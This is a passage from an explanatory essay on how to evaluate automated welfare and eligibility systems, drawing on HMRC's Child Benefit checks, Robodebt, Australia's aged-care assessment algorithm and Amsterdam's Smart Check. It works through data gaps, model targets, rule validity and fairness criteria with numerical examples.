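HMRC's own performance data were similarly incomplete. It counted ineligible claims and losses prevented, but didn't directly measure claimants' experience of the enquiries. It couldn't tell the National Audit Office how long families had waited on average for their payments to resume, or how many had received the 14-page form it sent to people who had travelled to Europe. Its complaint figures covered all Child Benefit enquiries together. Phone calls were an earlier sign of trouble, rising from 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later, but HMRC didn't realise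 it had to act until around the middle of October.

HMRC then acted fairly fast. By mid-November it had run a simplified PAYE check on the open cases and reinstated 5,327 payments. When it resumed new enquiries in March 2026, it did the PAYE check first and used Home Office data that included ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC excluded Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland, and now gave families a month to reply before suspending payments. The form for people who had travelled to Europe went from 73 questions to 15, and people could now use it to declare that they hadn't travelled as planned.

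By 27 July HMRC had closed about 650 of the new cases and found almost half of them ineligible, which Marks compares with 39% in the first rollout. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the 39% includes people whom the PAYE check would now remove at the start. Without the 5,327 people that check cleared, 9,010 of the remaining 18,467 in the first rollout were ineligible, or 49%. So there is little sign yet that targeting has improved beyond the effect of restoring the old check. The ineligible share of the new cases may still rise, since ineligible cases tend to take longer to close.

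### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows that an existing record can be misleading. The grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes it in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Regulations from April 2022 made applications online-only, and software verified each applicant's income by checking bank accounts and government databases. In many cases the software's decision was final. One income test checked for any bank deposit, so a short-term loan or money received on behalf of a relative could count as income.

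The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and as of 24 August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the appeal.

The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Gaffley attributes this to the new application process, but the totals don't show how many of those who dropped out were entitled to the grant. Some eligible people may never have applied because they had no internet access, and they would not appear in the refusal figures either.

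### What an omitted variable does to a model

Flight records and bank deposits at least have a meaning that an official can question. In a predictive model, the effect of a missing fact may be hidden inside the weight of another one. Mukundan and colleagues give the standard formula. Suppose an outcome Y depends on two things:

Y = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε,

where ε is random error that neither of them predicts. If the modeller has only X₁ and fits a straight line, the slope b₁ will differ from the true β₁ by

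b₁ − β₁ = β₂ × Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

The difference is zero if X₂ doesn't affect the outcome or doesn't vary with X₁. Otherwise, the effect attributed to X₁ includes part of X₂'s effect.

In the rent fund, let Y be a tenant's risk of eviction in per cent, X₁ the number of months she is behind, and X₂ equal to 1 if she has a court hearing and 0 if not. Say the true relationship is Y = 10 + 2X₁ + 20X₂, and the past cases look like these four tenants:

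| Months behind | Hearing | True risk | Prediction from months alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | no | 14% | 20% |
| 3 | yes | 36% | 30% |
| 4 | yes | 38% | 40% |

Here Cov(X₁, X₂) = 0.5 and Var(X₁) = 1.25, so the slope is too high by 20 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 8. The model adds ten percentage points of risk for each month of debt, but the true figure is two. It still accounts for 86% of the variation in risk among these tenants, and it would do just as well on held-out cases of the same kind.

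Two unusual tenants apply. One is a month behind and has a hearing on Thursday. Her true risk is 32%, but the model predicts 10%. The other is four months behind, with a patient landlord and no hearing. His true risk is 18%, but the model predicts 40%. If the city has money for only one more grant, it will give it to him, even though her risk is higher. Thousands of extra cases in which long debts and hearings go together would only make the city more confident in the slope of ten percentage points per month.

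### Getting the missing fact

Somebody who knows the field has to think of the missing source. They can start by listing the ways an eligible person could end up with a suspicious record. Benefits advisers could have helped HMRC with this, but HMRC told The Detail that it had consulted advice groups only once, in a video meeting without minutes. One adviser later suggested asking people whether they had taken the flight.

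A second source, like a second check, should make different mistakes from the first. PAYE records did, because a cancelled holiday can make flight data misleading but doesn't affect payroll records. Ferry data could correct some of the flight data's mistakes, but neither source covers crossings at the Irish border. Even a good second source may support one conclusion but not its opposite. A current job in PAYE records is decent evidence that someone lives in the UK, although some people work for UK employers from abroad. Having no such job on record is hardly evidence that someone has left, since PAYE doesn't cover the self-employed. South Africa's software also used several sources, but it could still mistake a loan in the bank data for income.

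Asking the person can reveal unrecorded facts, such as the seizure at the gate. But they may answer falsely or not at all, so a reply may need checking, and a missing reply calls for a second attempt through another channel.

No organisation can collect everything, so it needs some rule for when to stop. Let c be the cost of obtaining a fact, p the probability that the fact would change the decision, and L the loss avoided when it does. The fact is worth seeking if

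p × L > c.

If a PAYE check takes £5 of staff time and clears 22% of cases, it pays for itself as long as a wrongful suspension does more than £23 of harm. At the pilot's rate of 12%, the threshold would be £42. The share of cases a check would clear, p, is unknown when nobody has collected the relevant fact. Staff can estimate p through a pilot or through audit sampling, in which they collect the fact for a random selection of cases.

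The loss of privacy should count as part of c. HMRC already held the PAYE records, so using them intruded little on claimants, whereas the ferry and rail data extended the matching to more of people's journeys. Some claimants found the requests for bank statements and medical records intrusive. Asking only whether the person travelled is much less intrusive, and HMRC can keep the longer form for people whose first answer leaves doubt. The rule also counts against gathering data just in case it proves useful. HMRC has tested or is reviewing border entry, credit reference and other data, but has not yet found another source that reliably improves its judgement of where people live.

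Delay does more harm in some cases than in others. A family on Child Benefit keeps receiving money while HMRC waits for a reply. The tenant applying to the rent fund has a hearing on Thursday, so a month of enquiries would amount to a refusal. The city would do better to pay her now and check afterwards, even though it will sometimes pay a debt that someone else has already cleared.

One objection to asking before suspending payments is that it increases fraud losses, because ineligible people receive another month of payments. Suspension also prompts people to get in touch, according to an internal HMRC document that The Detail obtained. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so four more weeks of payments cost about £180. For 9,300 ineligible families of that size, the total is about £1.7 million, compared with savings of £60 million, and HMRC could recover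 some of it.

The same rule applies to each case. If 39% of the flagged families are ineligible, asking first costs an average of 0.39 × £180, or about £70, per family. It spares the other 61% a wrongful suspension, so asking first is worthwhile if each wrongful suspension does more than about £115 of harm. That seems likely, because although HMRC backdated the payments, these families spent weeks without the money while they collected documents and made phone calls. If 95% of the flagged families had been ineligible, the threshold would have been £3,420, and suspending first would have been much easier to defend.

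## Whether the rule is right

The rent fund could turn away the wrong people even if the city knew every fact about its applicants. Its income limit is $3,000 a month for households of any size, so it excludes a family of five earning $3,100. People who call a rule like this wrong may mean several different things, and each complaint needs different evidence.

| Standard | What it requires | How a decision can meet it and still be wrong |
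|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the coded rule | the software does what its code prescribes | Australia's Robodebt software averaged incomes as programmed, but the law didn't allow the averaging |
| Faithful to the law or stated policy | the coded rule is the one that the law or policy lays down | the rent fund follows the council's limit and refuses the family of five |
| Faithful to the purpose | the rule serves the aim behind the law or policy | the grant goes to the tenant who needs it most, but arrives after her eviction |

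A decision can also fail an earlier standard and meet a later one. A caseworker who pays the family of five breaks the council's rule but may well keep them in their home.

### Turning a law into code

Programmers have to make choices even when a law is little more than a number. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to write software that would issue speeding tickets for the drive. The programmers worked separately, with the same speed data and the same limits. Their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

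Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second, and a car spends a minute at 33 miles per hour where the limit is 30. One program issues 60 tickets. Another treats the minute as a single offence and issues one, while a third allows a margin of 5 miles per hour and issues none. All three work as their programmers intended, so testing each program against its own code would find no errors.

The researchers asked some of the programmers to enforce the letter of the law and others to enforce its intent, and those following the letter issued far more tickets. Another group worked from a specification that had been through legal review, and their results were closer together but still not identical. The programmers had no legal training and the tickets were only an exercise, so a real agency would probably do better. But somebody at the agency would still have to decide whether a minute of speeding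 is one offence or 60, and that decision falls to a programmer if the specification leaves it open.

Australia's employment department, DEWR, had to examine its Targeted Compliance Framework when the system was already in use. The framework checks whether jobseekers meet conditions such as attending appointments, and can stop their payments if they don't. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that an IT error had led to 964 automatic and unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025). DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* lists two reviews. One examined whether decisions followed the legislation, and the other compared the IT system with policy and business rules. Neither review would show whether stopping someone's payments helps them find work.

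### Robodebt's averaging error

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on how much a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. If people didn't supply their payslips, the software spread the yearly figure evenly over the fortnights.

Consider someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13. Her average is

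(13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0) / 26 = 1,000,

so the software sees an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. She claims only while she is out of work and correctly receives 13 × 500 = A$6,500. With an income of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to just 500 − 0.5 × 900 = A$50 a fortnight. The software therefore calculates a debt of 13 × 450 = A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

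Averaging gives the right total if earnings are steady. With this simplified benefit, it also gives the right total for someone who claims all year on uneven pay, as long as the pay stays between A$100 and A$1,100 a fortnight. A tester who tried only cases like these would have found nothing wrong. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the division is correct.

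In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found in 2023 that officials had received internal legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that the proposed averaging did not comply with the legislation. The government's response, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet), opens with the Commission's description of Robodebt as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Federal Court's 2021 judgment approving a settlement put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, against over 430,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

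The Commission also blamed the automation itself, calling the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*). A person using averaging would also have broken the law, but could not have sent out hundreds of thousands of debts and might have noticed that a former claimant had stopped working in June.

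Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, made a related mistake for much longer. It unlawfully apportioned wages between benefit fortnights from about 2003 to December 2020, according to Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report*. During that time, the agency could have defended a new calculation by showing that it matched thousands of earlier ones.

### Whether a model measures the right thing

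For predictive models, the corresponding question is usually whether the developers chose the right target, which is the recorded outcome the model predicts. A model can predict that outcome very well even if the outcome is a poor stand-in for what the organisation cares about.

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture (the "construct"), such as illness, diligence or need. Part of this is discriminant validity, which requires that the measure doesn't capture something else instead. A questionnaire for depression, for instance, should not mainly pick out people with anxiety. The two conditions often occur together, so some overlap is expected, but a doctor who confuses them may choose the wrong treatment.

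Mukundan and colleagues give a case where construct validity is fairly easy to establish. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that leaves visible signs on the retina. A model built to detect it in retinal photographs has a clearly defined target, and developers can compare its output with the judgments of eye specialists. Even here, a good result supports only the claim that the model detects the disease in photographs. A particular clinic would need further evidence to decide whether to use the model for referral or treatment decisions.

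Fraud is harder, because it depends on what the claimant intended. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used a model to predict whether a benefit claim contained an inaccuracy, which included honest mistakes as well as fraud. Suppose 100 claims contain an inaccuracy and 20 of those are fraudulent. A model that flagged all 100 and nothing else would score perfectly on its target, but 80 of the claims it flagged would not be fraudulent.

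The best-known study of a mistaken target is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan (2019). US hospitals used a commercial model to choose patients for an extra-care programme meant for people with complex health needs. The model predicted the cost of each patient's care. Spending seemed a reasonable proxy for illness because sick people generally cost more to treat.

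But spending also depends on how easily people can get care. If two patients each need $10,000 of treatment, and one receives 80% of it and the other 50%, their bills are $8,000 and $5,000. A model that predicts these bills perfectly will rank the second patient as less ill. This happened to many Black patients, whose care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients.

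The model predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy wouldn't have exposed this problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with the patients' actual illnesses. They then worked with the developer on a target that combined health with spending, which reduced the gap in illness by 84%. The model and its data are about a decade old, so the figures don't describe today's hospital software. The method is still useful wherever someone has records that measure the real goal more closely than the target the model was trained to predict.

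### A statistical test for discriminant validity

Often there is no such record. Coston's test needs only some outcomes that are reasonable stand-ins for the real target, which she calls permissible proxies, and one that the model should not predict, the impermissible proxy. The test checks whether the model predicts the permissible proxies better than the impermissible one.

In the rent fund, the city wants to know who will lose their home. A court-ordered eviction is a permissible proxy. An impermissible one might be renting from a large company, because companies may file court papers sooner, and a model could end up finding their tenants when it should be finding people in trouble. With one permissible proxy, the test works as follows:

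1. Take a set of past cases and convert the model's score into two probabilities, one for eviction and one for having a company landlord. Coston uses Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities separately for each outcome.
2. On other cases, measure the error of both probabilities. A common choice is the squared difference between the probability and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
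3. For each case i, subtract the error for eviction from the error for having a company landlord, which gives Δᵢ.
4. Use a statistical test to see whether these differences tend to be above zero.

Suppose a tenant was evicted by a landlord who isn't a company. If the predicted probabilities were 0.7 for eviction and 0.6 for a company landlord, the errors are (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36, so Δ = 0.27. If the test finds that the differences tend to be positive, as here, that is evidence that the model predicts eviction better. If it finds no such tendency, the result is inconclusive, because the model may be predicting the wrong thing or there may be too few cases to tell. With several permissible proxies, the test ranks the errors within each case and checks whether the impermissible proxy usually has one of the largest.

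Coston tried this test on models that predict law students' first-year grades from admission test scores and college grades. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The test established discriminant validity for gender but not for race, even in a model trained specifically to keep a second model from predicting race.

The result for race is less informative than it looks. About 93% of the people in the data were white, so giving everyone a 93% probability of being white produces an average squared error of only 0.93 × 0.07 = 0.065. First-year grades were split at the median, so giving everyone the same probability produces an error of 0.25. The ordinary model's correlation with grades was just 0.22, which lowers the error to about 0.24. Fitting the probabilities separately doesn't remove this difference. No realistic model of grades could get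 below 0.065, so the test would withhold clearance on race whether or not the model contained any information about it.

A fairer comparison would measure how much each prediction improves on guessing the average, which the squared correlations roughly indicate. For the ordinary model they are about 15% for race and 5% for first-year grades, so there is good reason to worry about that model. For the model trained to hide race they are about 1% and 3%, which is more reassuring than the test result. Coston warns against relying on correlations because they don't control the rate of false conclusions, and this calculation doesn't either.

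Even a test without this problem could only rule out the impermissible proxies that someone thought to name. The city would not learn that its model was detecting company landlords unless it suspected this and had recorded who the landlords were. Coston recommends that developers reconsider the prediction task after a persistent failure, before trying one model after another until something passes.

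### Australia's aged care assessments

Support at Home is an Australian programme that pays for help such as cleaning and preparing food for older people living at home. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the person's funding level, and another sets their priority in the queue. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have not been allowed to change either result, even if they think it is clinically wrong. They still help prepare a support plan, but within the limits the software sets, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026).

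*Aged care single assessment system*, a page from Australia's national audit office, describes the tool as using a "rules-based algorithm". The tool is more like a very long version of the rent fund's conditions than a model that keeps learning from new cases. A person with all the rules could in principle work out the result by hand, but the public didn't have them for almost a year.

The tool includes 11 assessment instruments that researchers had already validated. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that each instrument has an error rate and that the errors compound when the instruments are combined. If each were right about 95% of people, a figure invented for illustration, and their mistakes were independent, all 11 would be right about only 0.95¹¹, or 57%, of people. That isn't the accuracy of the whole tool, because a small mistake in one instrument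 often won't change the final funding level, and mistakes in opposite directions may cancel out.

The bigger problem is that the rule for combining the scores could be wrong even if all 11 instruments were perfect. For example, two of them might measure difficulty with mobility and memory, each from 0 to 10, and the rule might add the scores and give more funding from 12 upwards. Someone with severe dementia who walks well scores 1 + 10 = 11 and misses the extra funding by one point, while someone with moderate difficulties in both scores 6 + 6 = 12 and gets it. All four scores are correct, but validating the instruments one at a time can't show whether the first person needs less help. Open Forum found no studies of how well the integrated assessments predict the services people receive or what happens to them.

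The health department tested parts of the system, citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied in a report of 26 October 2026 that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). This difference in versions probably also explains why Aged Care Guide reported, from a Senate hearing, that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. Using the 200,000 assessments to adjust the algorithm also didn't test the adjusted version on new cases.

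The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and called the tool a "technological black box". He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. The first was to explain automated decisions and publish the rules behind them, and the second was to have a body monitor and audit them. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* also reports that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. If some did not, even a good rule may have been applied to poor answers.

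The Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy or establish how often people received a wrong result. This is easy to miss in the press coverage. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, for example, describes many of the outcomes as inappropriate. The Ombudsman's report contains troubling complaints, but they can't show how common such cases are. One came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

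Figures from formal reviews are not much better. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those they decided. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, so 59% is surely much higher than the error rate across all decisions. Another 215 people withdrew, and the totals don't show why.

The department could measure clinical accuracy directly without much difficulty by taking a random sample of 400 past assessments and asking several clinicians to choose a funding level for each. The clinicians would not see the algorithm's result or each other's answers. If two clinicians agree on 70% of people, an algorithm that agrees with a clinician on 70% is doing about as well as another clinician would. The direction of the disagreements also matters. Open Forum warns that the algorithm may set funding systematically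 lower than experts would, and an agreement rate alone wouldn't reveal this.

### The ban on overrides and the government's reply

Accounts conflict on how the ban on overrides came about. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove assessors' power to override the algorithm. But in March 2026, Aged Care Minister Sam Rae said that talk of a removed override was based on a "misunderstanding", according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2026). The evidence to the inquiry is more convincing. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) also includes an email that shows officials preparing "dot points on override" on 14 October 2025, about two weeks before the launch. In June, HelloCare (2026) reported that assessors had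 previously been told they could use their clinical judgement. It also reported that Lynda Henderson, a member of the working group that helped design the tool, considered the result a betrayal of the group's intentions.

Rae's main defence was that a qualified person still carries out the assessment, and that the automated part is only the "application of the Aged Care Rules", which must treat everyone equally. If the software applies the Rules correctly, this rebuts the charge that its decisions depart from the law, but it doesn't address assessors' complaints that a result is clinically wrong, which are about what the Rules produce.

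Anderson recommended changing the law so that the officials who make assessment decisions can replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. In their reply to the report, Rae and Health Minister Mark Butler acknowledged hearing that the system "isn't always getting it right".

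A Senate committee went further and called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms. This was one of 19 recommendations in its interim report, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Senators argued that the tools frequently underestimate people's needs, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The opposition has introduced a bill to allow overrides. The Senate has passed it, but the government is blocking it in the lower house, according to a petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, whose author supports the change.

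Part of this dispute is about what the tool is for. The department says funding is limited and standard rules share it out consistently and equitably. Its critics want each person to receive the care that a clinician thinks they need. In Parliament of Australia's *Concluding comments*, an earlier Senate committee held that rationing care through a fixed number of packages is "fundamentally at odds with a rights-based aged care system". On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help. If the budget stays the same, raising one person's funding may make somebody else wait longer. So a result can misjudge one person's needs and still be a defensible way to divide the money. The independent review will need to say whether it is testing how well the tool judges needs or how well it divides the money.

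### Whether evaluators should judge policy

One might object that judging the rule is not a system evaluator's job. Elected politicians decide how much to spend on aged care and who should come first. An evaluator who calls their rule wrong may just prefer a different policy, and voters can't remove an evaluator.

This objection has little force against the first two standards. Parliament never authorised Robodebt's averaging, so pointing out that it was unlawful defended Parliament's decision. The objection has more force against the standard of purpose. Laws often have several aims, and an evaluator who emphasises only one can make almost any rule look like a failure. The programmers who tried to enforce the intent of a speed limit had a similar problem, because they had to decide for themselves what that intent was.

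But evaluators can show what a rule does without deciding what it ought to do, and politicians often don't know what it does. Orange City Life reported Anderson's conclusion that the health department had set up a legal framework without understanding important parts of it, and perhaps still didn't understand them. If the department didn't understand the framework, most members of Parliament probably didn't either. They also couldn't have examined the details of the funding algorithm, because the department didn't publish them until eleven months after the launch.

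An evaluator could compare the rent fund's flat $3,000 limit with one that starts at $2,000 for a single person and rises by $500 for each additional household member.

| Household | Monthly income | Rent | Left per person after rent | Flat limit | Limit by household size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tenant | $2,900 | $1,000 | $1,900 | qualifies | refused |
| Family of five | $3,100 | $1,600 | $300 | refused | qualifies |

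She could then run both rules on last year's applications and count who gains and who loses. What to count is also a judgement, so she should report both the single tenants who would lose a grant and the families who would get one. She might find that 150 families would newly qualify and 120 single tenants no longer would. The council could still keep the flat limit after seeing these figures, perhaps because it is easier to explain or because single tenants have fewer other sources of help.

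## Whether the treatment is fair

The council could defend its flat $3,000 limit without any figures, simply because it is the same for everyone. People often defend fixed rules this way, and the argument has three steps:

- Fairness requires treating like cases alike.
- A deterministic rule always gives the same answer on the same data.
- A deterministic rule therefore treats like cases alike, and is fair.

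Two caseworkers may read the same file differently, so whether a tenant gets a grant can depend on who handles her application. Software removes that kind of luck. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out that people can also plan around a rule that stays fixed. A tenant who knows the income limit can work out whether an extra shift would disqualify her.

But the second step is about data and the conclusion is about cases. Write w for a tenant's actual situation, r(w) for the city's record of it, and f for the rule. The decision is then

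f(r(w)).

Two tenants with the same record always get the same decision, but two tenants in the same situation might not, because their records can differ. Tenants in different situations can also have the same record, and so get the same decision.

Applicants in different situations can have the same record. The fund's form has no field for a court date, so a tenant with a hearing on Thursday looks the same as one whose landlord is happy to wait until spring. Two neighbours who owe the same rent can also have different records. If only one has a written lease, only that neighbour can document the debt and get a grant.

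The software works correctly in both examples, and making it more consistent wouldn't help. Consistency may even concentrate the harm on the same people. If caseworkers decided, the tenant without a lease might find one who accepts a letter from the landlord, but the software will refuse her every time she applies.

A rule can also be consistent but have no good reason behind it. The same textbook chapter gives the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. Following the scholars Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, it calls this arbitrary in a different sense from deciding haphazardly. Automation protects people against haphazard decisions, but not against consistent rules that lack a good reason.

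### Fair procedure

Procedural fairness is about how an organisation reaches a decision. It usually has four parts:

- Notice: the person learns that somebody is making a decision about them, and what it concerns.
- Reasons: the organisation explains the result well enough for the person to dispute it.
- A hearing: the person can present facts and arguments before the decision is final, perhaps only by letter or phone.
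- An appeal: someone with the power to change the decision looks at it again.

A decision can be accurate but procedurally unfair. Suppose a city's rent fund turns down a tenant who earns $3,400 a month, which is correct under the council's income limit. In its letter, the fund writes only "not eligible" and doesn't mention an appeal. She can't tell whether the city applied the limit correctly or mistyped her income.

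Procedurally fair treatment can also lead to a wrong decision. Her neighbour earns $2,800, but his employer's payroll letter wrongly lists his income as $3,200. The city warns him that it is about to refuse him, shows him the figure and listens to his objection, and a second officer reviews the case. The employer has gone out of business and he was paid in cash, so he can't prove the mistake. Both officers reasonably rely on the letter and refuse him.

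According to the textbook chapter, organisations owe people a justification for decisions with serious consequences, out of respect for their interests. On this view, the first tenant has grounds for complaint, though someone who values procedure only as a way of catching errors might say she has none. A justification would also have been useful to her, because if she had known that she was $400 over the limit, she could have stopped waiting and tried a charity.

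Another objection is that people can't fully explain their own decisions, so it is unreasonable to expect explanations from software. The chapter replies, citing the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, that institutions require reasons because human decision-makers are hard to read and prone to bias. Software that takes over an office's work should therefore meet the requirements that applied to the office.

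In practice these protections are often missing. In one major European city, few of the welfare recipients under investigation realised that an automated system had scored them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), blames cost, because hearings and appeals need staff, which automation is supposed to reduce. He describes vendors who promise full automation and then, after an error, point to fine print requiring a human to always make the final decision.

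### Similar people, similar decisions

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar decisions. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes it as comparing the outcomes of people who are close to each other according to a given measure of distance. For the rent fund, it could look like this:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ k × d(x, y).

Here g(x) and g(y) are the grants for two tenants, d(x, y) is the distance between them, and k limits how fast grants may change with distance. The current rule fails for any reasonable k. A tenant with an income of $2,999 may get $2,000, while a tenant with $1 more gets nothing. The city could fix this by reducing the maximum grant by $2 for each extra dollar of income, from $2,000 at an income of $2,500 to zero at $3,500.

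Choosing the distance is harder. A single tenant and a family of five, each with an income of $2,900, are identical when compared by income alone but far apart when compared by the money left per person after rent. The formula works with either distance, and people who disagree about the income limit will probably disagree about the distance too.

### Comparing groups

Group fairness compares how a system treats whole groups, such as women and men. Suppose a model flags benefit applications for investigation. Three kinds of comparison are common:

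- Equal selection rates: the model flags the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: among people whose applications are fine, the model wrongly flags the same share of each group (the false positive rate). Among people whose applications contain errors, it catches the same share of each group.
- Equal meaning of a score: a flag is right equally often in each group. For a model that gives probabilities, a score of 0.3 should mean a 30% chance in every group, which statisticians call calibration.

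A model usually can't satisfy all three criteria together, though each sounds reasonable. This conflict caused a long argument about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. But Narayanan notes that COMPAS does satisfy other criteria, such as calibration.

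In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why this can happen. For example, a model might review applications from two groups of 1,000 applicants. The base rate, or share of applications that contain an error, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the applications with errors, and 80% of the applications it flags contain errors.

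| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with errors | 500 | 200 |
| Errors caught (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All flags, of which 80% are right | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Applications without errors | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

An honest applicant in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B, even though a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. The selection rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 20% for group B.

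The general formula takes only a few steps. Let p be the base rate, t the share of true cases that the model catches, and v the share of flags that are right. Out of N people, the model correctly flags t × p × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without errors gives

false positive rate = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

If t and v are the same in both groups but p isn't, the false positive rates must differ unless the model's flags are always right (v = 1) or it catches nobody.

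Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent trade-offs in the fair determination of risk scores* (2017). Let a be the average score of people with errors and b the average score of people without. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate:

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b, and therefore p × (1 − a) = (1 − p) × b.

Suppose a and b are the same in both groups. If a is below 1, then b/(1 − a) equals p/(1 − p), so the two groups must have the same base rate. If a is 1, then b must be 0, so the model predicts perfectly.

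So the conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or the model makes no mistakes. It is also small when base rates are close. If group A's base rate were 21%, its false positive rate would be 5.3%, compared with 5% in group B, and few people would object.

If the conflict remains, somebody has to decide which equality to give up. The city could equalize error rates by raising group B's false positive rate to 20%, but this would increase the wrong flags there from 40 to 160, and only half of the group's flags would then be right. The better choice depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. A false positive hurts an honest person if it leads to an investigation, but if flags lead to rent grants, the people harmed are mostly those the model misses.

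Someone should also question the base rates. If caseworkers have investigated group A more thoroughly for years, they will have found more errors there, even if both groups make the same number. Even a real difference may have a cause the city can remove, such as a form that is confusing in translation. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues for dealing with such causes before optimising the model.

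### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair model, and it let outsiders examine the result. Its welfare department began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to screen new benefit applications. Caseworkers were already sending suspicious applications to an enforcement team, which could ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

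The model used 15 pieces of information, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. The model flagged an application as "investigation-worthy" if it scored above 0.56. A flag didn't mean rejection. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checks whether a flagged application needs investigating, a second investigates, and a third decides.

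The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement. That subjectivity affects the fairness tests as well as the training. If investigators are too suspicious of migrants, they will record some of the model's wrong flags as correct, and the model will look fairer to migrants than it is.

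The city's main measure of fairness was the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, calculated this and three other measures for the first version of the model:

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
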